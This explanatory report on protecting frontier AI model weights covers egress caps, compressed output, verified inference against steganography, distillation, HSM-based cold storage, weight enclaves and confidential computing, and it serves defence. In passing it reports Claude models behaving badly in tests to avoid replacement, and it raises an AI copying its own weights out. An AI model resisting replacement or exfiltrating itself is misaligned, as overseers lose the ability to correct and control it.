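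Theft prevention has to be more reliable for model weights than for a cryptographic key that can be revoked. In a simple model, the expected harm from theft is p × h × D, where p is the probability of theft, h is the harm per week of misuse, and D is the number of weeks the thief can use the secret. If a bank discovers and revokes a stolen key within a week, D is 1. If stolen weights stay useful for two years, D is about 104. With the same h, a lab would have to make theft about 100 times less likely than the bank does to face the same expected harm. Real harm does not accumulate so evenly, but the lab cannot shorten D after the theft, so it has to reduce p.

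Stolen weights lose commercial value as better models replace them, but their danger declines much less. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued, matching a stolen model after two years would take an eighth of the original computing power, and the thief's commercial advantage would shrink accordingly. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon this year can give the same help in two years.

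Labs can imitate key rotation to a limited extent. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, includes the idea of regularly rearranging the numbers in a model without changing its behaviour. This is possible because many of a model's internal components can swap places, as long as the connections between them move too. Pieces copied before a rearrangement don't fit with pieces copied afterwards. This hinders a thief who is still collecting parts of the model, but it doesn't stop one who already has a complete copy from using it.

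Stolen weights cannot be revoked, which also undermines one justification for leaving some attackers out of scope. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) excluded states that specifically target the company, and about ten groups with comparable resources, on the grounds that the model should not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That may be true of the first thief, but a state can pass its copy to an ally or lose it to a criminal group that the model would help a great deal. The justification therefore holds only if the excluded attackers keep the stolen weights secure.

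### Size as a defence

Model weights are much larger than a cryptographic key, so limiting the rate of outgoing data might delay their theft until somebody notices. One terabyte of weights (8 × 10^12 bits) takes about 2.2 hours to send at 1 gigabit per second, 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second, and 93 days at 1 megabit per second. A 256-bit key takes about a quarter of a millisecond even at the slowest of these rates, so no practical limit could protect it.

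Anthropic introduced such egress limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They were among more than 100 new security controls, and Anthropic described them as more experimental than the others, many of which follow established practice elsewhere. The first limits were preliminary, and the company expected to lower them until an intruder would find it very difficult to take the weights undetected, even after compromising much of the rest of its systems. Anthropic's announcement gives no figures for the limits, so outsiders can't put them into the formula.

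Anthropic reported that setting the limits on outgoing data had already made suspicious traffic easier to spot, because its staff had to find out what data was leaving and why. It added that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. In February 2026, it said the limits made the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" more time-consuming and easier to detect, a more modest claim than it ultimately hoped to make.

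Thiergart and colleagues propose in their draft that a hardware device at the edge of each weight enclave physically limit the outgoing data rate, so the cap would hold even if an intruder controlled the software inside and nobody detected the attempt. Anything too large for the connection would have to travel on encrypted physical media, much as IANA moves copies of the root key. This restriction could be severe for a lab. Training a model across several sites requires frequent exchanges of large amounts of data, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that it may be infeasible under this rule.

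Egress limits protect the unencrypted weights inside the enclave, but a lab still needs to guard its encryption keys. An encrypted backup or a drive in transit is already outside the enclave, so a thief who obtains it needs only the 32-byte key, which can be sent anywhere at once. A network cap also does not stop an employee from carrying out a storage device, so a lab that relies on a cap must also search people and control equipment.

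### How much data does a busy service send out?

A cap on output has to leave room for the answers that customers pay for. Thiergart and colleagues say the weights must therefore be much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary; otherwise, a lab needs other controls. This condition is easier to meet in their main case, a lab that uses its model internally for AI research. The lab can put systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave. It can also discard the model's intermediate reasoning before sending out a result, or send a summary of many results instead of all of them.

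The 2024 post from Redwood Research argued on economic grounds that a public service's output would stay manageable. A lab that expects a model to process vastly more tokens in use than in training would do better to spend more on training a stronger one. Over its lifetime, a lab's best model should therefore process at most ten to a hundred times as many tokens as were used to train it, and perhaps far fewer. By a well-known rule of thumb, efficient training uses about 20 tokens per weight. Most of the tokens a model processes are input, which doesn't have to leave the data centre. On favourable assumptions, the text a model sends out over its lifetime amounts to about as much data as its weights.

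The post gave the scheme about a 25% chance of cheaply guaranteeing that attackers would have to get past physical security to extract the weights, and a 60% chance of being a useful line of defence without such a guarantee. The main uncertainty was the ratio of output to model size.

More recent estimates are less favourable. *Text compression can help secure model weights*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a researcher working on the problem, estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about a terabyte in size. A commenter using published token counts estimated 1 to 10 terabytes of output per data centre per day, and the same range for the size of a model. Both estimates are rough, and OpenAI's total covers several models at many sites, but they suggest that a busy service can send out as much data in a day as the favourable version of the 2024 argument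 allowed for a lifetime.

A terabyte a day is an average of about 93 megabits per second. If a lab capped outgoing traffic at that rate, an intruder who took over the whole connection could copy out a one-terabyte model in a day. The actual cap has to be higher because traffic has peaks. If it were twice the average, there would on average be enough spare capacity for an intruder to copy out the model in a day without delaying any customers.

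Another commenter objected that somebody would surely notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. The post's author agreed, and regards the cap as a backstop that gives the lab time for monitoring and response. An intruder who wants to stay hidden can use only part of the connection, so the theft takes longer. The cap matters most against an intruder who doesn't care about being noticed, provided the lab can react before the theft is complete. With one day to react, the lab needs staff with the authority to disconnect a profitable service at night in response to an alarm that may be false.

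Where a lab applies the cap matters as much as the rate. A limit of 1 megabit per second on each of 1,000 servers allows 1 gigabit per second in total, so an attacker could copy out a one-terabyte model in 2.2 hours, instead of the 93 days it would take at 1 megabit per second. The lab therefore has to cap the combined traffic of every route out of a site. When several cloud platforms have copies of the same weights, the loosest cap among them determines how well the weights are protected.

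### Changing the ratio

The S in the formula may be smaller than the stored file, because a thief could compress the weights before copying them out. Brown and colleagues found that weights can be compressed far more than usual practice suggests, which could shorten a theft from months to days. A lab should therefore calculate its margin from the size of the smallest version of the model that would still be useful to a thief.

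Egress limits give smaller models less protection from the start. Labs offer cheap, fast models whose total text output far exceeds the size of their weights. The same is true of a customer's private adjustments to a public model, which may total no more than 200 megabytes. The LessWrong post estimates that a group of about 20 AI researchers generates more outgoing traffic than that in a day. Egress limits work best for a lab's largest and most closely held model, which is usually the one it most needs to protect.

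Labs can also reduce R by compressing what they send to customers. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), a team that includes two Anthropic researchers, measured how much compression is possible in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. Their method places the same weaker model on both sides of the boundary. That model predicts each next token of the answer, and the system sends only enough information to correct the prediction. Predictable text therefore takes almost no data to send, and the receiving side reconstructs the answer exactly.

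On real conversations with chatbots, this method reduced text to 18% of its original size. Adapting the weaker model to particular subjects reduced this to 9%. If all of a service's output compressed that well, its cap could be about 11 times lower, and the one-day margin would grow to 11 days. On mathematics and coding problems, asking the large model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible before compression reduced them to about 3%, which would extend the margin to about a month. Customers would then receive either a shorter answer than the original or one that the weaker model had expanded again.

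The most extreme version sends only ten bits. The small model attempts a problem, then asks the large model ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. Only the large model's answers cross the boundary. The small model then tries again. Depending on the test, it corrected between 7% and 72% of the answers it had got wrong, but much of the gain came from the extra thinking. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Rinberg and colleagues looked at problems that only stronger models had solved. The small model corrected 7.9% of them with the large model's help and 6.5% when it answered its own questions. According to the LessWrong post, the technique is not ready for production.

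These figures are for text only. Images, speech and video take up much more space, so a service that offers them needs a much higher cap.

Another approach is to check what the outgoing data contains. An intruder who controls a server might hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers (steganography). *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to detect this. A model chooses its words partly at random, but if the lab fixes the starting point of the random numbers, a separate trusted server can repeat the calculation and should get nearly the same answer. Small differences arise from the way chips round numbers, but larger ones suggest that someone has altered the text.

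For an open model with 30 billion weights, this check left room for hidden data in less than 0.5% of the traffic. The researchers estimate that it would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200. By then the lab may have replaced the model, although a dangerous one would still be worth protecting. The largest model they tested is far smaller than a frontier model, and the check covers only data sent out as answers. It also depends on a second set of servers that the intruder has not compromised. Still, it seems more promising than a cap alone, because it restricts what a thief can send without restricting what customers receive.

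### Copying abilities without the weights

A rival can acquire many of a model's abilities without taking its weights, by asking it a great many questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but most labs' terms of service forbid customers from using distillation to build competing products.

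In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that their joint advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, these companies have used billions of tokens from millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy. The agencies allege that Moonshot drew on 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. The companies reportedly spread their requests across many accounts, cloud providers and resellers to avoid detection.

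Weight custody doesn't stop this, because the model is doing what the lab built it to do. An egress limit doesn't help either. At roughly two bytes per token, ten billion tokens come to about 20 gigabytes, or 2% of the size of a one-terabyte model, and the limit already allows for that traffic because it consists of ordinary answers to paying customers. The available defences are to verify who the customers are, look for patterns in their requests and close suspicious accounts. Closing an account cuts off further access, which a lab can't do once weights are stolen, but the lab can't retrieve the answers already collected.

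Sources disagree about how well distillation substitutes for having the weights. Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, said in April 2026 that it lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Brown and colleagues, citing earlier academic experiments, note that distilled models typically perform significantly worse than the originals. Both claims can be true, because a distilled model may match the original on the tasks its makers collected answers for and do worse on others. This gap in performance is one reason attackers would still want the weights themselves.

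The methods used to build a model can leak too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a lab can gather its weights on a few secured servers, but its techniques are spread across code, documents, messages and the memories of its staff. An employee can give away an important technique in a conversation at a conference. A cap on outgoing data is useless for a secret that small, as it is for a key, and the lab cannot store it in an HSM either. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, or dividing up the knowledge so that few people have all of it, though they expect this to disrupt daily work more than guarding the weights does.

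## Can weights be divided into a rarely touched store and copies in daily use?

Organisations that guard keys usually keep their most valuable key offline and do their daily work with a different key, whose loss would do less harm. A lab can't divide a model in service this way, because the copy on a public server contains the same secret as the copy in a vault. But a lab also owns many weights that it seldom runs, and it can keep those offline, much as other organisations keep their most valuable keys.

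### A valuable key offline and a lesser key online

A certificate authority (CA) has a root key, whose public half comes installed in browsers. The CA uses the root key only occasionally, mainly to certify its issuing keys. The issuing keys sign certificates for websites all day, so they have to be on a network. If someone steals an issuing key, the CA revokes it and uses the root key to certify a new one. The affected websites need new certificates, but browsers still trust the root. A stolen root key does far more damage, because browser makers have to remove it through software updates and every certificate that depends on it becomes invalid.

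Industry rules reflect this difference. In 2020 the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree on standards, required CAs to keep root systems offline or air-gapped, but required only a "Secure Zone" for issuing systems. A later version of the rules (CA/Browser Forum, 2025) defines an air-gapped system as one physically and logically separated from all others.

The internet's naming system divides the work in a similar way. The root key stays offline, while Verisign does the daily signing with the zone signing key, which it changes every quarter. A thief with the zone signing key could forge entries in the root zone, but only while that key had a current signature from the root key, which lasts at most 21 days. The operators could replace the zone signing key without changing the public key built into computers around the world.

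Cryptocurrency exchanges limit how much a thief can steal by dividing their money between wallets. Whoever has the private key to a wallet can spend the money in it. An exchange keeps the key to its "hot" wallet on a connected server to pay customers who withdraw money, and keeps the keys to its "cold" wallets offline. If it holds 100,000 bitcoins and leaves 2,000 in the hot wallet, a thief who breaks into the server can take 2% of the total. Transfers between the wallets are a weak point. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit by tampering with the software its staff used to approve a routine transfer out of a cold wallet.

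### Why a model in service has no lesser secret

A thief who copies model weights from any server gets everything in the vault, whereas one who steals an issuing key does not get the root key, and one who empties a hot wallet does not get the cold wallet. The vault still protects the lab against losing the model, but it does almost nothing to keep the model secret.

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of being stolen from its vault, and a 2% chance of being stolen from each of the four cloud platforms that run it. If the risks are independent, the chance that somebody steals the model in a given year is 1 − 0.999 × 0.98⁴, or about 7.9%. A perfect vault would lower that to 7.8%. Removing the model from one platform instead would lower it to about 6%.

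Restricting who may use a model does not make the weights in daily use less sensitive either, since Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 has the same weights as the publicly available Fable 5.

A lab could create a less valuable set of weights for daily use by training a smaller model on the answers of its best one. It would serve the smaller model to the public and run the larger one on a few internal machines. A thief who broke into the public servers would get only the weaker model. The lab still couldn't revoke the stolen copy, and it would have to stop selling access to its best model.

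### Sorting weights by use

A lab has to find all its weights before it can decide which to lock away. Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, said in the talk *Security* that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops. Once the lab has an inventory, it can protect each set of weights according to how often anyone needs it.

| Weights | Who needs them, and how often | Custody rule |
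|---|---|---|
| Retired models | Researchers, occasionally; customers, if the lab revives the model | Encrypt them, keep them offline at two sites and require a quorum to retrieve them |
| Old checkpoints | Researchers, rarely; engineers, if a training run has to restart | Set a deletion date when saving each one, and move the few worth keeping to the cold store |
| Finished but unreleased models | Testers, heavily for some weeks, then perhaps nobody | Run them at one isolated site, and move them to the cold store if the release stalls |
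| Models in internal use | Staff and AI agents, all day | Keep them on an isolated network where users can send requests but not reach the files |
| Models serving the public | Customers, constantly, at many sites | Use as few sites as possible, approve each new copy, cap outgoing data and erase copies when demand falls |

Deleting old checkpoints is the easiest way for a lab to reduce the number of weight files it must protect from theft. A training run that saves a two-terabyte checkpoint every six hours for 90 days produces 360 of them. Engineers need only the latest few to recover from a hardware failure, and researchers may want perhaps ten for later comparison. The lab can delete the other 350 or so, and the deletion should be automatic because people are likely to forget old checkpoints.

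Unreleased models are harder to assign to either the store or daily use. They can be a lab's most capable models, and testers need them running, but some may never reach the public. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relays Axios's reporting that NSA oversight of unreleased models works like "a secret regulatory regime" and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. Such a model is very valuable but has no customers, so it is a good candidate for cold storage, though the lab will be tempted to leave it running for its own researchers.

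The rule should depend on how a model is actually used, because its official status can be misleading. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chatbot, and to developers on request. Its weights therefore still need the protection given to a model serving the public.

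### A cold store for checkpoints

Suppose a lab wants to keep 40 checkpoints of two terabytes each. It generates a separate 32-byte data key for each checkpoint and encrypts the checkpoint with it. It then wraps each data key under a single master key. If W is a checkpoint, K its data key and M the master key, the lab stores two things for each checkpoint:

- the encrypted weights, E(K, W), which take up two terabytes
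- the wrapped key, E(M, K), which takes up 40 bytes with a standard wrapping method

The store then consists of 80 terabytes of encrypted files, 1,600 bytes of wrapped keys and one 32-byte master key. The lab keeps the master key in hardware security modules (HSMs) at two sites, and each site also has a full copy of the files and wrapped keys. An HSM unwraps a data key only when three of five custodians present their smartcards.

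Separate data keys limit the damage from a mistake, because retrieving one checkpoint exposes only that checkpoint's key and the other 39 stay encrypted. Replacing the master key also takes little work, since the HSMs only have to rewrap the 40 data keys.

To destroy a checkpoint, the lab can erase every copy of its wrapped key. Anyone who finds those 40 bytes in an old backup could use the HSM to unwrap them. If the lab isn't sure it has found every copy, it can create a new master key, use it to wrap only the data keys it wants to keep, and destroy the old master key at both sites.

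Now suppose a researcher needs checkpoint 17 to find out when a model first learned some dangerous skill. A retrieval could go as follows.

1. The researcher submits a request that names the checkpoint, the purpose, the isolated machine that will run it and the date for erasing the copy. A manager outside the research team approves it.
2. Storage staff carry a drive with the encrypted file to the machine and load it. At 10 gigabits per second, this takes about 27 minutes. None of them can read the file.
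3. The machine creates a temporary pair of keys in protected hardware. Staff bring the public key to the HSM, with signed evidence of which machine made it and what software that machine is running.
4. Three custodians meet at the HSM. Each checks the checkpoint number and the machine's public key against the approved request, and then they insert their smartcards. The HSM unwraps the data key internally, encrypts it with the machine's public key and releases the result.
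5. The machine recovers the data key and decrypts the checkpoint. It compares the checkpoint's hash with the one that the lab recorded when it stored the file, which would reveal any tampering.
6. On the agreed date, staff erase the readable weights and the data key from the machine. The lab then encrypts the stored checkpoint again with a new data key and destroys the old encrypted copies.

The custodians never see the weights or a readable key, and no single person can complete the retrieval. The fourth step needs the most care. Like the staff at Bybit, the custodians approve what a screen shows them, so each should check the details on a device that neither the researcher nor the storage staff can alter. The step also uses public-key encryption, which probably contains the weaknesses disclosed in December 2026, so the lab should use a post-quantum method for it.

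The quorum controls only the release of the key. After the fifth step, checkpoint 17 is readable on a working machine, and anyone who takes over that machine can try to copy it. A cold store therefore works best when retrievals are rare. If researchers ask for the same checkpoint every week, the custodians will start approving requests out of habit. The lab would do better to keep that checkpoint in an isolated research system.

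An encrypted archive also has to stay unreadable for as long as its contents are dangerous, perhaps for decades. According to Constantin, Axios reported that AI labs told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more computing power, though this is no reason to think that anyone can break the symmetric encryption in this example. A thief who copies the archive can wait for a better attack, and the lab can't re-encrypt the stolen copy, so the lab should guard the encrypted files as well as the master key.

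### Theft against permanent loss

Each measure against theft makes it easier to lose the weights for good. If both HSMs fail, or three of the five custodians lose their cards, the lab has 80 terabytes of data that nobody can read.

Keeping the master key at two sites makes losing it much less likely if the sites fail independently. If each site has a 1% chance of losing its copy in a given year, the chance that both do is 0.01%. The main risk is a single cause that affects both sites, such as a faulty update that staff install on both HSMs in the same week. The lab can reduce this risk by updating one site at a time and by using HSMs from different manufacturers, if they support a shared method for transferring the key.

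The lab can keep more copies of the encrypted files than of the master key. A third copy of the files protects against fire and disk failure, and it is useless to a thief without a key. Adding another copy of the master key would give a thief one more way to get into all 40 checkpoints.

The lab also has to test the store. IANA asks the holders of its backup shares to prove every year that they still have them, and a lab could similarly restore one checkpoint a year. The test should include running the model. The store therefore also has to include a description of the network the weights fit into and the software that turns text into tokens, because the weights are of little use without them.

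Anthropic needs this kind of storage to keep a public promise. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), it said it would preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model deployed for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It wanted to keep old models available for research and for users who value them. It also cited tests in which Claude models behaved badly to avoid replacement, and the more speculative possibility that models have welfare of their own.

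Anthropic called this promise a small and low-cost first step. A few terabytes of storage are cheap by a lab's standards, but decades of custody cost more, because custodians, HSMs and algorithms will have to be replaced along the way. The weights also have to remain usable, because Anthropic's *Model deprecations* expresses the hope of making past models publicly available again. The promise does not cover every checkpoint, so Anthropic can keep it and still delete most of what a training run produces.

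Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, argues that Anthropic should not have committed to preserving model weights. He imagines the company discovering, months after releasing a model, that the model is extremely good at designing biological weapons, hacking or improving itself. Keeping the weights could then be reckless, because an outsider might steal them or an AI might copy them out, so he argues that the company should be free to destroy them.

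He is right that even a good cold store leaves some risk, while deleting every copy leaves none. But deleting the retired model achieves little if a thief could get the same dangerous skill from a freely available one. If no other model has the skill, the case for deletion is strong, though researchers would lose the chance to study how it arose. As a compromise, a reader of Haggstrom's post suggested keeping the model in an air-gapped facility for safety research, with a fixed date for permanent deletion.

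Anthropic has since made an exception to its promise to preserve weights. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, exempts "extreme cases", such as a legal requirement to delete the weights, but does not specify whether danger alone would count. A lab that makes such a promise should decide in advance who can order a deletion, because the quorum that protects a model from theft could also delay its destruction.

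The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic's original commitment lasted only for the company's lifetime, and he suggested arranging for others to take over the weights. Anthropic now intends to look for a way to preserve them even if it ceases to exist. Bankruptcy could make it hard to assemble a quorum, because the custodians may lose their jobs in the same week, while a court-appointed official looks for assets to sell. While still solvent, Anthropic would need to provide a successor with the encrypted files and an HSM with the master key, and ensure that the successor has custodians of its own.

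### Weight Enclaves for the copies in daily use

Weights in daily use can't stay encrypted in a vault, so they need a building and a network designed to keep them in. Thiergart and colleagues propose two layers in their draft standard for SL5. The outer layer is a network with no connection to the outside world. It can join several buildings, including a lab's city offices, over encrypted links. Inside it are Weight Enclaves, which contain the machines with direct access to the weights. Staff and AI agents on the outer network can send requests to a model in an enclave but can't open the model's files.

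This layout lets engineers stay in the city while the weights sit in a remote data centre. Thiergart said in the 2025 talk that it would be extremely hard to get all the engineers at frontier labs to move to the desert. The city office still has to meet the physical requirements of the outer network, including sealed rooms, radio shielding and a ban on wireless devices. Where two sites connect, the lab has to place two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the link.

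Each enclave occupies a single facility. A lab can have several enclaves but may not network them directly, and anything above the limit on outgoing data has to travel on encrypted physical media. Each enclave still connects to the outer network through controlled interfaces, which carry requests and newly approved code. An intruder in one enclave might therefore reach another through the outer network.

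The draft requires software inside an enclave to be tested and signed, and it also prohibits interactive coding there. This severely restricts AI researchers, who often write a few lines of code, look at the result and write a few more. In an enclave, each change would first have to be tested and signed. If that took one working day per change, 20 small changes that might otherwise fill an afternoon would take about a month.

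Thiergart and colleagues reduce this burden by moving many experiments out of the enclaves. AI models can write and run research code on the outer network, in confined machines with few privileges, without a full human review of each program. A protected model can also write a high-level plan for an experiment and leave less capable models outside to carry it out. This should work well for research on new training methods, which labs often try first on small models. It helps much less with studying the calculations inside the protected model, because that work needs both direct access to the weights and a lot of trial and error, which the enclave rules keep apart.

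Training across several sites would suffer most. Conventional training methods combine the machines' gradients, the corrections they calculate for the weights, at every step. For a model with a trillion weights, one full set of gradients at two bytes each amounts to two terabytes, which would take about 185 days to send at a limit of 1 megabit per second. A courier could deliver it on a few drives within a day, but at ten seconds per step, each site would complete 8,640 steps between daily deliveries, and the copies at different sites would drift apart.

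The draft's one suggestion, which it labels speculative, is to exchange gradients between sites by courier once a day during reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Much of the computing goes into the practice, which each site can do separately. Nobody has shown that daily exchanges would work for a frontier model. The task force also asks for evidence on whether a long-distance connection could ever be secure enough to replace the courier. Until these questions have answers, a lab that adopts the rule would have to fit its main training run into one facility or accept a less efficient run.

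A model in an enclave can't serve the public. In her talk, Thiergart had listed whether inference could continue at SL5 as an open question. The draft resolves it only for users inside the lab. A public service can still follow several of the rules, such as running only signed software on the machines that hold weights, forbidding staff to write code on those machines, and keeping the number of buildings small. These measures would stop many insiders and ordinary intruders, but the connection to customers would remain open to attack.

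### Carrying weights by hand

In May 2025, OpenAI delivered the weights of o3, a reasoning model, by hand to Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Its representatives arrived with armed security and carried the weights in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The recipients installed the model on Venado, a supercomputer not connected to the wider internet. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that o3 was running there on a classified network for researchers at three national laboratories, but did not describe the delivery.

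Neither account mentions whether OpenAI encrypted the drives. Guards can deter a robbery, but they can't prove that nobody copied a drive before it reached the briefcase. Encryption would protect against such copying if the key travelled separately. The sender could encrypt the weights with a key made for one journey and keep that key until the recipient had checked the seals. If a briefcase went missing, the sender would destroy the key, and the thief couldn't read the weights. A lab needs a disposable key because it can't abandon a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, whereas IANA can abandon a new root key if it loses track of a package.

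Once the weights were running on Venado, they were in daily use again, but on another organisation's premises. Vox reports that demand was overwhelming from the start and that scientists used the model from their desktop computers much as they would use any chatbot. Moving Venado to an isolated, classified network cut off several research projects that had been using the machine. This was a major reason the laboratory planned two new supercomputers, one for weapons research and the other for less classified science.

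## Can a model run on hardware that never reveals its weights?

A model can run on chips that hide its weights from the rest of the server, with little loss of speed if engineers configure the system well. This protection is much weaker against someone who can physically open the server. A hardware security module (HSM) is built to resist physical attacks, but no HSM can run a frontier model.

### Why an HSM can't hold a frontier model

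An HSM needs very little memory, because four megabytes can hold more than 100,000 keys. A trillion-weight model takes up two terabytes, which would fill the usable memory of 11 Nvidia B200s, large chips made for AI data centres.

A model also has to read its weights for every token it generates, though many large models use only some of their weights for each token. If a trillion-weight model uses 5%, it reads 100 gigabytes per token, or five terabytes a second at 50 tokens a second. A B200 can read about eight terabytes a second from its own memory. An HSM could leave the encrypted weights outside and fetch the ones it needs, but fetching them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take 80 seconds per token.

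An HSM is also far too slow to run the model. The model in this example needs at least 50 billion multiplications per token, or 2.5 trillion a second to serve one user at 50 tokens a second. A fast HSM that makes 10,000 RSA signatures a second performs roughly ten billion multiplications in that time, and a public service has thousands of users at once.

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) contrasts weights with root CA keys and cryptocurrency in cold wallets, which their owners can keep offline. It notes that hardware for protecting online keys exists but supports only a limited range of operations.

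A lab can still use an HSM to guard the short key that decrypts the weights. This works with existing equipment but doesn't protect the weights while they are in use. The alternative is to build an HSM's protections into the AI chip itself, which only chipmakers can do. Current systems use an HSM for the key and a partly protected chip for the weights.

Experts rate both approaches as important. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research, ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security measures and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 researchers about 105 areas of work. Respondents rated managing weight keys and confidential computing as highly important, but doubted that $10 million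 over two years would bring significant progress in either. Each respondent rated only a few areas, so each score reflects only a handful of opinions.

### Attestation-gated key release, step by step

In attestation-gated key release, a key service gives a machine the key that decrypts the weights only after the machine's chips have signed a satisfactory report about themselves. Nvidia's *Architecture Summary* describes a typical design, in which the model runs in a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a separate computer, and the server's operator can ordinarily read its memory. In a confidential one, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that the operator's software can't obtain.

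1. The lab encrypts the weights and sends them to the server, along with the software that will run them. Anyone who copies the weight files from the network or the server's disks gets only encrypted data. The lab has to trust the people and machines that prepare the software, because malicious code that enters before the lab approves it will pass every later check.
2. The server starts the software in a confidential virtual machine. The processor calculates a hash of the software as it loads, then signs a report with the hash and details of the processor itself. The graphics processing unit (GPU), the AI chip that will run the model, signs a similar report. The lab has to trust the chipmakers' designs, factories and signing keys. An attacker who has stolen a chip's attestation key can sign a false report for a machine with no protection at all.
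3. The key service checks the reports against the lab's policy. It traces the signatures back to the chipmakers' root keys, compares the hash with a list of approved software, and rejects chips whose built-in software has known flaws. The reports include a random number that the service has just issued, so an attacker can't reuse old ones. The lab has to trust whoever runs the service and edits the policy. An attacker who can edit it can approve their own software and obtain the key without forging anything.
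4. The HSM unwraps the key to the weights. It then encrypts that key with a public key that the virtual machine created and included in its report, so that only this virtual machine can read it. The lab has to trust the HSM and its administrators. An attacker who can send requests to the HSM in the key service's name gets the key, and then needs only a copy of the encrypted files.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them over an encrypted connection to the GPU, which decrypts them into its own memory. The lab now has to trust the software that runs the model. If a flaw in that software lets a customer's request run the customer's own code, the attacker can read the weights despite all the earlier checks.

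Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* acknowledges most of these weaknesses. The design should stop a server administrator from reading memory and a thief from taking readable weights off a disk. It does not protect against malicious software from the model's owner, flaws in the software that runs the model, or a compromised administrator of the key service. Nvidia also excludes physical attacks and side channels, which are indirect clues such as how long a calculation takes.

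People can't approve every release of a key. If a lab has 10,000 servers and each restarts once a month, the service releases about 330 keys a day. The rules for releasing keys, set by the lab's list of approved software, change much less often, so the lab can require several people to approve each change, as IANA does for each use of the root key.

A lab also has to decide who checks the reports. The *Confidential Computing Primer* from the AI company Cohere describes one of its products, which uses an Intel service called Intel Trust Authority so that the cloud operator doesn't do the checking. But when the server has an Intel processor, Intel both makes the chip and checks its report.

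The same method can protect customers' data. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, sets out design principles and security risks for such systems. Irregular says these systems can protect both weights and user data. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* adds that attestation must be mutual when both the data and the model are secret.

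### What current chips protect

Early versions of confidential computing suited only small programs. Systems such as Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) had little memory and needed specially written software, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. Confidential virtual machines, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, removed most of these limits.

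Nvidia extended the protection to GPUs with its H100 chip. In confidential mode, the processor and the GPU encrypt the data passing between them, and the GPU blocks access to its memory from outside the protected area. Newer Blackwell chips, including the B200, also encrypt traffic between the GPUs in a server. A large model needs this because its weights are spread over several GPUs.

The weights in the GPU's own memory are not encrypted. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that a GPU reads its weights so often that decrypting them each time would slow it down too much. The chip instead restricts access to that memory, which stops other software but not necessarily someone who can probe the hardware.

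Confidential mode also protects data only within a single group of linked chips. Jain and colleagues identify Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, as the largest group it can cover. One rack can easily hold a two-terabyte model. A lab that spreads a model over several racks has to encrypt the traffic between them by other means, and any chip without confidential mode leaves a gap in the protection.

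### The cost in speed

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares models run with and without protection on a server with eight B200s. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tests smaller models on a rented H100. The table gives the loss of throughput, the amount of work done per second.

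| Model and task | Chips | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, answering requests | 1 H100 | 15% |
| 30 billion weights, answering requests | 1 H100 | 17% |
| 8 billion weights, standard software | 1 B200 | 34–39% |
| 72 billion weights, software adapted to confidential mode | 1 B200 | Usually about 1% or less |
| 229 billion weights, well configured | 4 B200s | 1.5% |
| 229 billion weights, well configured | 8 B200s | About 3% |
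| Training models of about 40 billion weights | 8 B200s | 10–13% |

Most of the variation between the B200 results comes from software. The main processor sends the GPU short commands, and Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds to each one. One common program sent about 185 commands for each step of writing an answer, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Engineers can avoid most of this delay by recording the commands once and replaying them as a package. In an artificial test, this cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

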